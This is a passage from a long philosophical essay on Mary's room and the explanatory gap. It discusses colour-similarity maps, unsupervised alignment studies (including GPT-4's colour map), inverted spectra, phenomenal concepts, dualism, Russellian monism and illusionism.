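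The theory also offers an explanation of why people believe they experience more than they can report. In George Sperling's 1960 experiments, participants briefly saw a grid of letters. They could name the letters in whichever row he asked for, but not the other rows, and they said they had seen more. Ji and colleagues suggest that the final state held the letters of that row, a summary of the grid, and an estimate of how much the summary left out. Participants could then correctly report that they had lost detail without being able to report the detail itself. This explanation would hold whether or not the lost detail had ever been conscious, which the theory leaves open.

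### What a blind listener lacks

The theory is less successful when Ji and colleagues extend it to two people. Alice sees red and tries to describe it to Bob, who has been blind from birth. Entropy is a poor measure here, because it reflects only how reliably two things go together. If Bob thought of Beethoven exactly when Alice thought of tennis, his thoughts would carry full information about hers without resembling them. So they turn to *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length in bits of the shortest computer program that produces a given result. On average, a program that reconstructs Alice's experience S from her message m and Bob's brain need be no longer than

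H(S|m) + K(Alice|Bob) + c.

The first term is the information still missing from Alice's message for someone who knows how her brain works. The second is the length of the shortest program that converts a description of how Bob's brain works into a description of how Alice's works, and c is a constant. Ji and colleagues suggest that this partly explains Mary's ignorance, because her brain differs from those of people who see colours.

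But the formula only sets an upper limit on the program's length, and a high limit doesn't show that the program has to be long. Mary also has a complete description of Alice's brain. If she added it to the program's input, the second term would be close to zero. Ji and colleagues consider their view closest to Lewis's claim that Mary gains an ability. That may be right, but then what she lacks is an ability rather than a number of bits.

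Ordinary colour codes raise the same difficulty. Computers commonly specify a colour with 24 bits, which is enough to give each of ten million shades its own code. Anyone can read a code aloud as six characters, so language can distinguish these shades even though everyday vocabulary has only eleven basic colour words. A sighted listener can type the code into a computer and see the shade, but a listener blind from birth who hears the same code still does not know what the shade looks like.

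### Matching two maps without colour names

Researchers can recover much of the structure of colour experience without asking anyone to describe a colour. They ask people how similar pairs of colours look, and a computer arranges the colours so that similar ones lie close together. *Exploring the role of structuralist methodology in the neuroscience of consciousness* describes the result, in simplified form, as a cone. Height represents brightness, distance from the central grey axis represents saturation, and direction represents hue. The wavelengths of visible light lie along a line from about 400 to 700 nanometres, but the hues form a circle, because purple looks similar to both blue and red.

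The simplest way to compare two people's maps is to check whether both people give the same pairs of colours similar ratings. This assumes that their experiences of the same red sample correspond, which is part of what we want to know. *Unsupervised alignment* avoids the assumption by ignoring which sample is which.

For example, suppose Ana rates the difference between red and orange as 1, between red and blue as 5, and between orange and blue as 6. We also have Ben's ratings, but with the names removed. He rates the difference between x and y as 5, between x and z as 5.8, and between y and z as 1.2. There are six ways to match his colours with hers. If y is red, z is orange and x is blue, the squared differences between their ratings add up to

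(1 − 1.2)² + (5 − 5)² + (6 − 5.8)² = 0.08.

Exchanging red and orange gives 1.68, and each of the other four matchings gives more than 30, so the ratings alone are enough to identify Ben's colours.

The version that researchers use, called Gromov–Wasserstein optimal transport, also allows partial matches. It looks for weights Γ that make

Σ (Dᵢⱼ − D′ₖₗ)² Γᵢₖ Γⱼₗ

as small as possible. Here, Dᵢⱼ is the difference between colours i and j on the first map, D′ₖₗ is the difference between colours k and l on the second, and Γᵢₖ is how strongly the method matches i with k. For 93 colours there are about 10<sup>144</sup> ways to match them one to one, so a computer has to search for a good matching rather than try them all.

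In *Is My "red" Your "red"?*, Kawakita, Tsuchiya, Oizumi and colleagues used this method on similarity judgements of 93 colours. The colours form 4,278 pairs, too many for one person to rate comfortably, so the researchers pooled the judgements of many people. Using similarity alone, they could correctly match maps from people with typical colour vision to one another, but not to maps from colour-blind people.

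A companion study, *Gromov–Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures*, measures the size of this failure with the *matching rate*, the percentage of colours that the method pairs with themselves. The rate expected by chance is about 1.08%, or one colour in 93. The rate was 7.53%, or seven colours, between people with typical and atypical colour vision, yet the ordinary correlation between the same two sets of judgements was 0.57. Someone who looked only at the correlation would think the maps were fairly similar and miss the differences that prevent them from matching.

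Pooling can also hide differences between individuals. In *Triadic comparisons reveal representational motifs in human color perception*, Zimnicki and Rogers had people compare 58 colours in groups of three and made a three-dimensional map for each participant. These maps helped predict judgements not used to make them, and certain patterns recurred across the maps. People may therefore agree about the main layout of the colours but differ in the details. *Principal bundle geometry of qualia* proposes using unsupervised alignment to find out whether two people's maps match closely or only in broad categories.

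Learning the same colour words probably does not fully explain why people's maps agree. Yusuke Moriguchi and colleagues reported in 2025 that children as young as three judge the similarities among nine colours much as adults do.

### The map without the colours

Many real blind people know something similar to the colour chart memorised by the imaginary woman who was blind from birth. In 2018, Armin Saysani and colleagues asked blind and sighted people to judge how similar colours were from their names alone. The colour maps based on the judgements of people blind from birth broadly resembled those of sighted people, though they varied more. A 1992 study by Roger Shepard and Lynn Cooper included people with red-green colour blindness. These participants judged colour samples as one would expect from their eyesight, but their judgements of colour names were much closer to those of people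 with typical vision. They had learned a map of the colours from other people, and it did not fit what they saw.

Blind people also understand how an object's colour relates to the kind of object it is. Judy Kim, Marina Bedny and colleagues reported in 2021 that blind adults agreed less than sighted adults about the colours of particular things. But both groups expected two fruits of the same kind to share a colour more often than two cars of the same kind, and they gave similar reasons. Both groups reasoned the same way about invented objects, so the blind participants had not just memorised facts about familiar ones.

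The brain may store what people learn by seeing colours separately from what they learn by hearing about them. In 2020, Xiaoying Wang, Yanchao Bi and colleagues scanned sighted people and people blind from an early age, looking for brain activity that reflected their knowledge of the colours of objects. They found it in a region of the left anterior temporal lobe in both groups, and in some other regions, including parts of the visual system, only in the sighted group. They concluded that the brain has at least two forms of knowledge of object colours, one derived from the senses and the other from language and reasoning.

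This is useful evidence for physicalists who think that Mary gains a new concept of something she already knew about, because it suggests that a person could have one form of colour knowledge without the other. But the scans measured knowledge about objects, such as the fact that strawberries are red. They don't show whether the sensory form includes a fact that the other lacks.

Language models also test how much of the map can be learned from words. In the Gromov–Wasserstein study, GPT-4's map matched that of people with typical colour vision well, and GPT-3.5's matched it less well. GPT-4's map correlated at 0.67 with that of colour-atypical people, but the matching rate was 1.08%, no better than chance. GPT-4 had apparently learned the majority's map in some detail.

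Both models are now several generations old, but newer ones are not necessarily better tests, because most leading models now learn from images as well as text, so their maps no longer show what words alone can convey. A 2025 study by Qihui Xu and colleagues, which also used models that are now old, found that models agreed with people less about the sensory features of concepts than about their other features, and that training on images helped. Giving a model a colour as text also complicates the test. Web designers write pure red as #FF0000, which stands for 255 units of red light and none of green or blue. In the same units, orange is (255, 165, 0) and blue is (0, 0, 255). A system that treats these numbers as coordinates can get part of the map by arithmetic, since red is 165 units from orange and about 361 from blue.

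The colour map is a substantial part of the truth about colour experience, and people can clearly communicate it to one another. But a blind person, a language model and a short program can all produce something like it, so having the map is poor evidence that someone, or something, has ever experienced a colour.

### First colours and new colours

The Norwegian vision scientist Knut Nordby came closer than most people to being a real Mary. He had complete *achromatopsia*, a rare inherited condition in which the retina's cone cells do not work. Colour vision depends on cones, so people with the condition see in shades of grey. Nordby wrote in 1990 that his thorough knowledge of the physics and physiology of colour did not help him understand what colours are really like.

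Gene therapy can now restore some cone function. In 2023, Ayelet McKyton and colleagues reported on four people with achromatopsia who had been treated in one eye. None described a dramatic change in their vision, but all consistently said that red objects on dark backgrounds looked different from before. This makes sense because the patients had relied on their rods, and rods and cones differ most in sensitivity at the red end of the spectrum.

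Standard clinical tests found no sign of colour vision, so the researchers designed new ones to investigate what the patients were describing. The patients could detect a coloured shape with the treated eye but not with the untreated one. They were slow to find it among other shapes, and slower when there were more shapes. The colours looked about equally light to both eyes, so the patients were probably not just detecting a change in brightness. The researchers concluded that the patients now perceived colour in some way, though it was very limited and unlike normal colour vision.

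The patients reported a change that the standard measurements had missed, and measurements then confirmed their reports. Neither the reports nor the measurements established what red looked like to the patients, who already knew that tomatoes are called red but had no other colours to compare this new appearance with. It is also unclear how much we can learn about Mary from this case. The treatment may have restored only weak signals, and the patients' brains had developed without them. In Jackson's story, however, Mary's visual system must work normally as soon as she leaves the room.

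People with normal colour vision can also see a colour for the first time. The retina has three kinds of cone, most sensitive to long (L), medium (M) and short (S) wavelengths. Their sensitivities overlap, so any ordinary light that stimulates the M cones also stimulates at least one other kind. In 2025, James Fong, Ren Ng and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, described a system designed to stimulate the M cones alone. They mapped individual cones in a small patch of the retina, tracked the eye's movements, and aimed small doses of laser light at the M cones. They called the resulting colour *olo*, after the binary code 010, for no L signal, full M and no S.

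The five participants described olo as a blue-green more saturated than any they had seen. Light of a single wavelength is normally the most saturated light of its hue, but the participants had to add white light to olo before the two matched, so olo lay outside the normal range of colours. When the researchers deliberately made the laser miss its targets, the participants saw only the laser's ordinary colour.

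John Barbur, a vision scientist at City St George's, University of London, objected that olo is not a new colour, only a more saturated green. The dispute is largely about what "new colour" means, but it shows how much people can learn from the colour map. Olo lies beyond the edge of the ordinary map in a direction people already know, so readers who have seen blue-greens of increasing saturation can extrapolate a little further and form some idea of it. The researchers also had reason to expect a colour outside the normal range before anyone had seen one, because they knew how cone signals relate to colours on the map. This bridge principle came from many decades of experiments in which people matched colours. Somebody who had only ever seen grey could follow the calculation but would have nothing to extrapolate from.

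### Whether two people could swap colours

Suppose limes look to Ben the way tomatoes look to Ana, and tomatoes look to him the way limes look to her, with the shades in between shifted to match. Ben learned as a child to call tomatoes "red", so he and Ana always agree on colour names. Philosophers call this an *inverted spectrum*. It would go unnoticed only if Ben and Ana also agreed on how similar any two colours look.

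One could rotate or reflect a perfectly regular colour circle without changing the distance between any two hues. Kleiner generalises this, starting from a set E of labels that people give to their experiences and the relations among them that people can compare. An *automorphism* of E is a way of exchanging the labels that leaves all these relations unchanged. If some automorphism takes the label e to e′, we cannot tell from reports about the relations which of the two experiences a person is having. Kleiner writes [e] for the class of all labels that e could be exchanged with, and argues that ordinary scientific methods can identify the class an experience belongs to but cannot distinguish between experiences in the same class.

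Consider a map with just four colours:

| Layout of the map | Automorphisms, counting the one that changes nothing | Members of [red] |
|---|---|---|
| A square, with yellow opposite blue and red opposite green | 8 | Red, yellow, green, blue |
| A kite, with red and green equally far from yellow, and equally far, at another distance, from blue | 2 | Red, green |
| All distances different | 1 | Red |

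If the true layout is a kite, collecting more similarity judgements cannot show which of its two equal sides belongs to red. *More Data Cannot Break a Symmetry* (2026) makes this point in its title.

The real colour map is irregular. The most vivid yellow is much lighter than the most vivid blue, so someone with these two experiences exchanged would call lemons dark. Orange turns brown when it gets darker relative to its surroundings, whereas dark blue still looks blue. The number of distinguishable shades between one basic hue and the next also varies. A simple exchange of red and green is harder to detect than one of yellow and blue, but even red and green differ in how many shades lie around them.

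The alignment studies provide better evidence because they use the whole map. If the map had an undetected mirror symmetry, the reflected matching would fit as well as the correct one, and the method would find the correct one only by luck. The method found the correct matching for people with typical vision but failed when one group had red-green colour blindness. So the map is probably irregular enough to rule out any large rearrangement of the colours. Small exchanges between neighbouring shades would be harder to exclude, since they barely change the distances and people's judgements are never perfectly consistent.

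This still leaves one kind of inversion. When Kleiner applies his method to colour, he assumes that a large class of people have the same set of possible colour experiences as a standard observer. An automorphism rearranges the members of that set. But Ben's set might contain none of Ana's colours, yet have members related in exactly the same ways. Similarly, moving a tune up a semitone changes every note but keeps every interval, so you can't tell the key from the intervals alone, however irregular the tune is.

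Some researchers deny that this makes sense for colours. *Towards a Mathematical Structure of Global Phenomenal Consciousness* describes an approach that defines the redness of red by its relations to other colour experiences, such as being more similar to orange than to blue. On this view, if Ben's experiences stand in all the same relations as Ana's, they are the same experiences. Blind people can know about these relations too, but defenders of the view can reply that blind people do not have experiences that stand in them. Like Lee's diagrams, though, the definition relies on readers already knowing what an experience is. It also rules out Ben's different set from the start, and people who find that set conceivable will want a reason to accept the definition.

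Kleiner, by contrast, thinks that if [red] has more than one member, it is still an open scientific question why a person had one of these experiences and not another, even though no report could express the difference. He proposes theories that link experiences directly to physical states, whose basic quantities would come from E × P, the set of pairs of an experience and a physical state. He requires such a theory to hold however people relabel their experiences, just as physicists require the laws of general relativity to hold whichever coordinates they use.

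In the kite, for example, suppose a theory pairs brain state p₁ with red and p₂ with green. If we exchange the labels "red" and "green" and also exchange p₁ and p₂, the theory's list of pairs stays the same, so the theory does not depend on our choice of labels. But it still implies that two people who are both in p₁ have the same experience, which they could never have established by comparing their similarity judgements. We would therefore need reasons beyond similarity judgements to believe the theory.

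Such a theory would be useful only if different people's brains had comparable states. PsyPost's *Neuroscientists can now predict what color you’re seeing* reports an experiment by Michael Bannert and Andreas Bartels that suggests they do. The researchers aligned different people's brain responses using only black-and-white images. They could then predict which colour a person was seeing from how other people's brains had responded to colours. This goes beyond matching two maps by their internal distances, because it shows that colours produce similar activity in corresponding places. If the same brain state brings the same experience, there is some reason to think that tomatoes look much the same to Ana and Ben.

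Nida-Rümelin argued in the 1990s that genetics may predict some cases of inverted colour experience. One inherited form of red-green colour blindness gives the L cones the pigment that belongs in the M cones, and another does the reverse. A man who inherited both would have the two pigments swapped. If the rest of his visual system developed as usual, he might name and sort colours normally although tomatoes looked green to him. A physicalist can accept this, because his retina would differ from other people's. Only an inversion without any physical difference would refute physicalism, and no test could reveal one.

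## Whether the gap lies in concepts, in knowledge or in the world

No test could reveal whether two physically identical people might see different colours, so philosophers have asked why the state of a person's brain doesn't seem to settle what they experience. Some attribute this to our concepts, some to our ignorance, and some think the world contains two kinds of fact. Many start from the *explanatory gap*, Joseph Levine's term for what is missing when someone explains an experience by identifying it with a physical state.

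In *Materialism and Qualia*, Levine (1983) compares two statements, "Heat is the motion of molecules" and "Pain is the firing of C-fibres". C-fibres are nerve fibres that carry pain signals, and philosophers use them as a stand-in for whatever physical state pain turns out to be. Both statements seem as if they could have been false. But Saul Kripke had argued that a statement of this kind, if true, is true in every possible world, so we need to explain why it seems otherwise. In the case of heat, people who think they are imagining heat without moving molecules are really imagining something else that feels warm and makes mercury expand. This explanation fails for pain, because anything that feels like pain is pain. Kripke concluded that pain is not the firing of C-fibres, whereas Levine concludes only that the statement leaves something unexplained even if it is true.

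Before physicists discovered what heat was, people thought of it as whatever had certain effects. Once physicists had shown how moving molecules produce those effects, there was nothing more to explain. Physiologists can similarly explain how a pinprick excites C-fibres and makes someone pull her hand away. But our concept of pain also includes how it feels, and nothing about C-fibres explains why exciting them feels that way rather than some other way.

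One could reply that some facts have no explanation. Physicists cannot derive the strength of gravity from anything more basic, and Levine accepts this, but he finds it odd that an inexplicable fact should first appear in something as highly organised as a brain. He admits that he has no theory of when it is reasonable to ask for an explanation, so this is a suspicion rather than an argument.

The gap also limits what we can find out. Suppose we meet aliens with hydraulic nervous systems, who behave as if in pain whenever their D-valves open. Pain might be only the firing of C-fibres, or it might be either that or the opening of D-valves. Levine asks what evidence could decide between these claims. If we knew why the firing of C-fibres is painful, we would know which of its properties matter and could look for them in the aliens. Without that explanation, we could not tell which claim was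 true, even if one of them was.

Ned Block and Robert Stalnaker reply that identities need no explaining. It makes sense to ask how we know that Mark Twain was Samuel Clemens, but not why he was. Polcyn (2005), in *Phenomenal Consciousness and the Explanatory Gap*, accepts this, and accepts that we could have all the evidence we need that pain is a physical state. But he thinks we can still ask why we should think of that physical state as something that feels like *this*. A biographer can answer the corresponding question about Twain by explaining how one man came to have two names, but nobody has a similar explanation for pain and C-fibres.

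### Whether even water follows from physics

The contrast between heat and pain is sharpest if a good explanation lets one derive what it explains, as Chalmers and Jackson think it does. They hold that one can derive everyday truths about water from the complete microphysical description by reasoning alone (*a priori*).

Deriving truths about water may require premises about experience, because people partly think of water as something that looks clear and has little taste. Chalmers and Jackson therefore include truths about experience among the premises. A physicalist who accepts their argument has to derive those truths from physics too, because otherwise even the truths about water won't follow from physics alone.

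Block and Stalnaker deny that we can derive truths about water in this way, or that we need to. On their view, chemists discovered that water is H2O and accept it because it belongs to the best overall account of the evidence. *Reductive explanation, concepts, and a priori entailment* (2011) points out that the opposing view assumes that having a concept, such as the concept of water, includes being able to make certain inferences with it. This is plausible for simple cases, but it is less obvious that everyone with an ordinary grasp of the concept of water could recognise water in a list of particle positions. *Blocking the A Priori Passage* raises the same worry about bridge principles.

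If Block and Stalnaker are right, physicalists need not worry merely because nobody can derive experience from physics, but there is still a difference between water and pain. Chalmers (2006), in *Phenomenal Concepts and the Explanatory Gap*, points out that Levine later agreed with them about water and still found a special gap for experience. Many people find it easy to form a clear idea of a *zombie*, a creature physically identical to a conscious being but with no experience. It is much harder to form a clear idea of "zombie-water", which would match water molecule for molecule and not be water, and physicalists still have to explain this difference.

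### Old facts under new concepts

Terence Horgan gave one of the first conceptual diagnoses in 1984, in reply to Jackson's argument about Mary. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, he distinguished two senses of "physical information". A sentence expresses *explicitly physical* information if it belongs to an adequate physical account or follows from one. It expresses *ontologically physical* information if everything it refers to and every property it attributes is physical. When Mary looks at a tomato and thinks "Seeing red is like this", her thought may be about a physical property of her brain without appearing in any textbook or following from one. Her lectures gave her all the explicitly physical information, but not every way of thinking about the facts it describes.

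Jackson answers in a footnote to his 1986 paper that, if physicalism is true, someone who knows everything expressible in physical language knows everything. This does not require physicalists to hold that all knowledge is expressed in physical language. Horgan can accept Jackson's claim if it means that Mary knows every fact, and reject it if it means that she can think of every fact in every way. To refute physicalism, Jackson needs the second reading to follow from it, so he needs the further premise that whatever the physical facts determine can also be derived from them.

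Horgan's reply does not explain why the two ways of thinking are so disconnected that even Mary cannot reason from one to the other. Brian Loar proposed an answer in 1990. A hiker who has seen a certain cactus may recognise it again as "one of those", and a botanist may know the same species from its anatomy. Loar argues that phenomenal concepts are *recognitional concepts* like the hiker's, applied to our own experiences. A recognitional concept and a scientific concept of the same thing are not defined in terms of each other, so someone can have both without knowing that they refer to the same thing.

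The comparison creates a problem for physicalists. The hiker recognises the cactus by how it looks to her, which is a property distinct from its anatomy. If Mary recognised a brain state by how it felt to her, the feeling might likewise be a further, nonphysical property. Loar therefore holds that phenomenal concepts refer directly, meaning that the brain state triggers the concept without any other property mediating. Critics reply that triggering is not enough to explain how vividly an experience is present to us when we think about it.

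David Papineau, another physicalist, at one time compared these concepts to quotation. To talk about a word, we can put the word itself between quotation marks. Similarly, to think about an experience, we might think "that state: ...", with the experience itself, or an imagined copy, in the blank. This would explain why Mary needs to see red before she can have the concept, since until then she has nothing to put in the blank.

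Christopher Hill developed an idea that Nagel had sketched in a note, that we think about brains and about experiences with separate faculties. Nagel suggests that because we imagine the two in independent ways, a necessary connection between them could look accidental. But he adds that he cannot understand how a brain state could necessarily feel a certain way without a further explanation. His note removes a reason to think the connection is accidental, but does not explain how it could be necessary.

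Derek Ball and Michael Tye have argued that there are no phenomenal concepts of the kind these accounts need. People can think about many things they barely understand by relying on others who know more, so Mary could already share everyone else's concept of the experience of red. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Torin Alter's reply that she gains mastery of the concept when she leaves her room. This reply is plausible because Knut Nordby, a vision scientist who saw only in shades of grey, could use colour words competently.

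### Mary and the morning star

*Is the Knowledge Argument a Frege Puzzle?* (Sassarini 2025) argues that physicalists need nothing so special. It compares Mary with Jane, who knows that Hesperus is the brightest planet in the evening. Jane then learns that Phosphorus is the brightest planet in the morning, and later that Hesperus is Phosphorus (both are Venus). In her room, Mary calls the felt quality of seeing red "ph-red" and knows it as a physical property. After leaving, she sees something red without being told its colour, and calls the quality of that experience "wow". Later, someone tells her that wow is ph-red.

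Philosophers of language disagree about what Jane learns at the end, and Sassarini finds that each of their accounts also fits Mary:

- On Frege's account, "Hesperus is bright" and "Phosphorus is bright" express different propositions about the same planet. Jane and Mary both learn a new proposition but no new fact.
- On a contextualist account, the two sentences express the same proposition, but whether we can truly say that someone "knows" it depends on how she thinks of it. Jane and Mary gain new knowledge of an old proposition.
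- On a third account, there is one proposition, and how someone thinks of it makes no difference. Jane and Mary knew it all along, although they would not have put it that way.

One objection is that Jane rules out a real possibility when she learns that Hesperus is Phosphorus, since for all she knew, the brightest planets in the evening and the morning were different. Mary seems to have nothing comparable to rule out, because an experience of red could not have had a different quality. Sassarini replies that Mary learns that the experience she had on leaving was of the colour people call "red". This rules out a real possibility, since her captors could have shown her something green. Her discovery may sound trivial, but so do some ordinary discoveries about names, as when someone hears about James and later about Jimmy, then finds out that they are the same man.

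Howell gives a reason to think Mary's case is different. He proposes that anyone who fails to know a true identity is also ignorant of some other fact. Lois Lane, for example, does not know that Clark Kent is Superman, but she also does not know that he changes his clothes in telephone booths. Mary knows every objective fact, so if his proposal is right, she should not fail to know a true identity.

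We can test the comparison by giving Mary a timetable saying that her captors will show her a tomato at noon. At noon she can infer at once that wow is ph-red, and she has no possibilities about names or captors left to rule out. She still seems to learn something about how red looks. The puzzle about names therefore explains her last step, connecting the two concepts, better than it explains her acquiring the second one.

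Sassarini does address that earlier step, arguing that "knowing what it's like" is knowledge of a proposition. Italian and German have one verb for knowing that something is so and another for knowing a person or a place, and they would use the first here. On her view, Mary already knew the proposition in her room, and now thinks of it through direct acquaintance with the quality. Critics object that Mary's discovery seems more substantial than that. Sassarini answers that if "substantial" means that Mary learns new facts, the critics are assuming that physicalism is false. This is a fair answer, but acquaintance with a quality is not part of Jane's story, since someone who had never seen the sky could learn from a book that Hesperus is Phosphorus.

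### Chalmers's dilemma

Chalmers argues that no account of phenomenal concepts can do what physicalists want. They claim that human beings have some psychological feature, C, which explains why we face an apparent gap, and that physics can explain C. Let P be the complete microphysical truth. Let E be our epistemic situation, which includes the fact that our beliefs about our experiences are true and amount to knowledge. The argument is then:

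1. We can conceive of P without E.
2. If so, we can conceive either of P without C or of C without E.
3. If we can conceive of P without C, then P does not explain C.
4. If we can conceive of C without E, then C does not explain E.
5. So either physics does not explain C, or C does not explain our epistemic situation.

The argument requires zombies to be conceivable, not possible, and most physicalists who appeal to phenomenal concepts accept that they are conceivable. To support the first premise, Chalmers describes Zombie Mary. When she leaves her room, she acquires the ability to sort red things together, and perhaps the knowledge that she is in *this* state now. But she has no experience of red, so she has nothing to learn about what it is like. The second premise says that if P guarantees C, then zombies also have C, even though they do not share our situation. The third and fourth premises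 depend on a demanding notion of explanation, under which an explanation must make it plain why the thing explained is so.

He applies this to the quotational account. Suppose an engineer builds a system that can put one of its own states, N, into the blank in "that state: ...". If she replaced N with a different state, M, that did the same job, she would not expect the system to know anything different. Likewise, swapping two of the fruit robot's labels throughout the system changed none of its answers about fruit. If we instead assume that an experience fills the blank, replacing it with a different experience would change what the subject knew, but the account would then take experience for granted. Chalmers calls the first kind of account *thin* and the second *thick*.

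Katalin Balog replies that a zombie who says "I am conscious" also speaks truly, because its word "conscious" refers to a state of its brain. Zombies would then share our situation. Chalmers imagines two zombies arguing. One says that nobody is conscious except in the sense of having states with certain functions, and the other says there is more to it. Chalmers says the first zombie is surely right. He adds that even if we can conceive of zombies with a substitute for consciousness that they know as well as we know consciousness, we can also conceive of zombies without one, and his argument needs only the second kind.

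A more modest reply is that phenomenal concepts explain only why nobody can infer beliefs about experience from beliefs about the brain. Physics could explain that, since a zombie's brain would keep the two kinds of belief apart in the same way. Chalmers objects that the gap concerns knowledge as well as belief, because Mary finds out what seeing red is like and doesn't just acquire a belief she could not have inferred.

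This objection is correct, but it shows how much he has included in E. If nobody can derive from P what Mary's experience is like, nobody can derive from P that her beliefs about it are true. The first premise therefore follows almost immediately from the original gap, and a physicalist who accepts the gap should expect it. The physicalist can then say that Mary's new belief is true because the experience is a brain state, and that phenomenal concepts explain why Mary could not have reasoned her way to it.

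Chalmers would answer that her argument now depends on the identity, and that she needs a separate reason to believe it. The same applies to physicalists who reject his third and fourth premises because they think an identity needs no further explanation. If they are right, the original gap was harmless and they did not need phenomenal concepts to deal with it. He seems right about this. An account of phenomenal concepts can describe what our minds would be like if physicalism were true, but it gives an undecided person little reason to become a physicalist. Chalmers does not claim that his dilemma refutes physicalism. He thinks the most reasonable option for a physicalist is to accept that there is also a gap between physical processes and phenomenal concepts.

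### A physical world without a complete objective description

Howell thinks that nearly every reply to the argument about Mary implies that she has to undergo the experience to get what she gains, whether that is an ability, a phenomenal concept or a new use of "this". He concludes that the argument refutes *objectivism*, the view that an objective theory of the world could be complete. An objective theory, he says, cannot require anyone to be in a state of a certain type to understand states of that type fully. A theory of experience would require this, so not even God could fully understand what seeing red is like without having the experience.

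He anticipates the objection that this is only a limit on language. Some musicians can read a score and hear the music in their heads. We can imagine people who read neuroscience the same way, so that reading a description of a brain state gives them the corresponding experience. They could tell one another what any experience was like by handing over a page of neuroscience. But they would still understand the experience only by having it, so their success would not make the description complete by itself.

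Howell also imagines Mary's brother Mark, who knows everything about the pancreas and how a certain chemical affects it. When a colleague slips the chemical into his breakfast, Mark learns nothing new about its effects. Being in a state therefore does not generally teach us anything about it, so experience must be special in some way.

He calls this position *subjective physicalism*. On this view, every property in the world is physical, in that the microphysical facts determine it, but some physical properties can be understood only by those who have had certain experiences. Physicalists who think that lectures on physics could give a complete understanding of the world are therefore mistaken, and so are dualists who think that adding lectures on nonphysical properties could, because lectures can't supply the necessary experiences.

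Howell's view fits the cases of Mary, the bat and people who learn to echolocate. But it makes the explanatory gap permanent and doesn't explain why only some physical states are like anything from the inside. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also questions whether it is enough for physicalism that the microphysical facts determine everything else. *Emergentists* think that experience is something new that arises from matter, and some of them could also accept that the microphysical facts determine everything else. To distinguish his view from theirs, Howell would have to say more about what makes an experience physical, given that no objective description can fully convey it.

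### Two kinds of fact, or one with a hidden side

Dualists think the gap is in the world. In outline, they argue that we can conceive of a zombie, that what we can conceive of in the right way is possible, and that the physical facts therefore do not determine experience. *Reductive explanation and the 'explanatory gap'* lists Chalmers and the early Jackson among those who draw this conclusion, while Levine, Colin McGinn and Scott Sturgeon accept the gap but deny that dualism follows. McGinn thinks some property of the brain explains consciousness, but that human minds cannot grasp it.

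Dualists have to explain why we should trust what we can conceive about experience when what we can conceive about heat can mislead us. Many answer that an experience such as pain is exactly as it feels, whereas heat may turn out to be something other than it seems. Philip Goff, whose argument the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, uses this idea against physicalists who appeal to phenomenal concepts. If Mary's new concept reveals the nature of the experience of red, and that nature is physical, then she already knew it. But she does learn something about that nature, so Goff concludes that it is not physical.

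Physicalists who accept phenomenal concepts should therefore deny that these concepts reveal the whole nature of an experience. The fruit robot shows that this denial is coherent, since its labels seemed to the robot to have nothing inside, although its designer could read each label's number. A defender of Goff would reply that the robot was wrong about how its labels were built, and that nobody could be wrong in the same way about whether their headache hurts. Both sides can be right, because someone can know for certain that her headache hurts without knowing what hurting ultimately consists of.

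Dualists can still allow for the close connection between brain and experience by supposing that laws of nature, as basic as the law of gravity, link the two. Someone who knew those laws could predict other people's experiences from their brains. A more serious problem for dualists is that if physical causes are enough to explain everything our bodies do, nonphysical experiences seem to have no effects. This consequence eventually led Jackson to abandon dualism. It is especially awkward for pain. Hedda Hassel Mørch argues that knowing how pain feels gives us a kind of explanation of why people avoid it that no physical knowledge could, which is hard to reconcile with the view that the feeling has no effects.

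*Russellian monism*, named after Bertrand Russell, is an attempt to keep the dualist's arguments while avoiding this problem. Physicists describe what an electron's charge does, such as repel other electrons, but not what it is in itself. Alter suggests that all physical knowledge is likewise knowledge of structure, which one could express using only logic, mathematics, laws and perhaps space and time. Russellian monists think that something with a nature of its own must have this structure. They suggest that this nature is experience, or simpler ingredients that give rise to experience.

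On this view, Mary's lectures were incomplete because they could describe only structure. Experience would also have effects, because it belongs to the things whose behaviour physicists describe. Nagel's proposal of a single property with a mental and a physical aspect is similar. But there is no independent evidence of these hidden natures, and no one has explained how the natures of billions of particles could combine into one person's view of a tomato. It is also unclear whether adding qualities to physical structure would be enough. If Lee is right that we cannot derive even the structure of an experience from physics, the hidden natures would have to explain that structure too.

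### Explaining the appearance of a gap

Levine concluded that a materialist could escape his argument only by denying or dissolving the intuition behind it. *Illusionists* do this by denying that experiences have the ineffable qualities people attribute to them. They hold that a science of consciousness has to explain why people are so sure that experiences have these qualities. A milder version, which Chalmers also distinguishes, accepts that we are conscious and tries to explain only why we mistakenly believe there is a gap.

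McDermott's account of how a brain might come to believe in qualia is a start on this project. Schwarz's sensor variables would explain why such a belief might be useful, and neither explanation requires experiences to have ineffable qualities.

The obvious objection to illusionism is that an illusion is itself an experience. When a straight stick looks bent in water, it looks that way to someone. Illusionists reply that by "illusion" they mean a false belief or representation, which a system could have without anything further going on inside it. This reply avoids contradiction, but it is hard to accept about severe pain. If a doctor told a patient that her pain had no quality of hurting, and that her brain merely represented it as having one, she would probably not feel that this explained her pain away.

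Illusionists have a strong argument. Suppose neuroscientists could explain everything people say and believe about experience without mentioning any quality that physics leaves out. We would then have had the same beliefs whether or not such qualities existed, which would seem to undermine our reasons for holding them. A dualist can answer that we know our experiences by having them, so our evidence is the pain itself, not the belief that a brain process produces. An illusionist will reply that a zombie would say the same. The dualist will say that the zombie would be wrong, but this assumes that we have qualities the zombie lacks, which is what the illusionist denies.

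### What each view accepts

The views differ most clearly over whether the physical facts determine experience and whether anyone could derive it from them. Whether descriptions of experience can be translated into physical ones is less straightforward. If pain is the firing of C-fibres, true statements about who is in pain stay true when "the firing of C-fibres" replaces "pain". Loar and Sassarini can accept that such a translation exists, although nobody could find it by reasoning alone and it would not tell Mary what pain feels like.

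| View | Do the physical facts determine experience? | Could someone derive experience from them? | Could someone translate descriptions of it into physical terms? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levine in 1983 | Possibly | Not by any explanation we have | Possibly, but we could not tell which translation was right |
| Jackson, after he changed his mind | Yes | Yes, in principle | He does not need to say so |
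| Block and Stalnaker | They may | Physicalists need not say so | Possibly, through identities that scientists discover |
| Loar and Sassarini | Yes | Not without having the experience | Yes, but without conveying what it is like |
| Howell | Yes | No | Not completely |
| Dualists | No | Only with added laws linking the two | No |
| Russellian monists | Not if "physical" covers only structure | Not from structure alone | No |
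| Illusionists | Yes, as far as experience is real | Yes, as far as experience is real | They need only explain why people describe it as they do |

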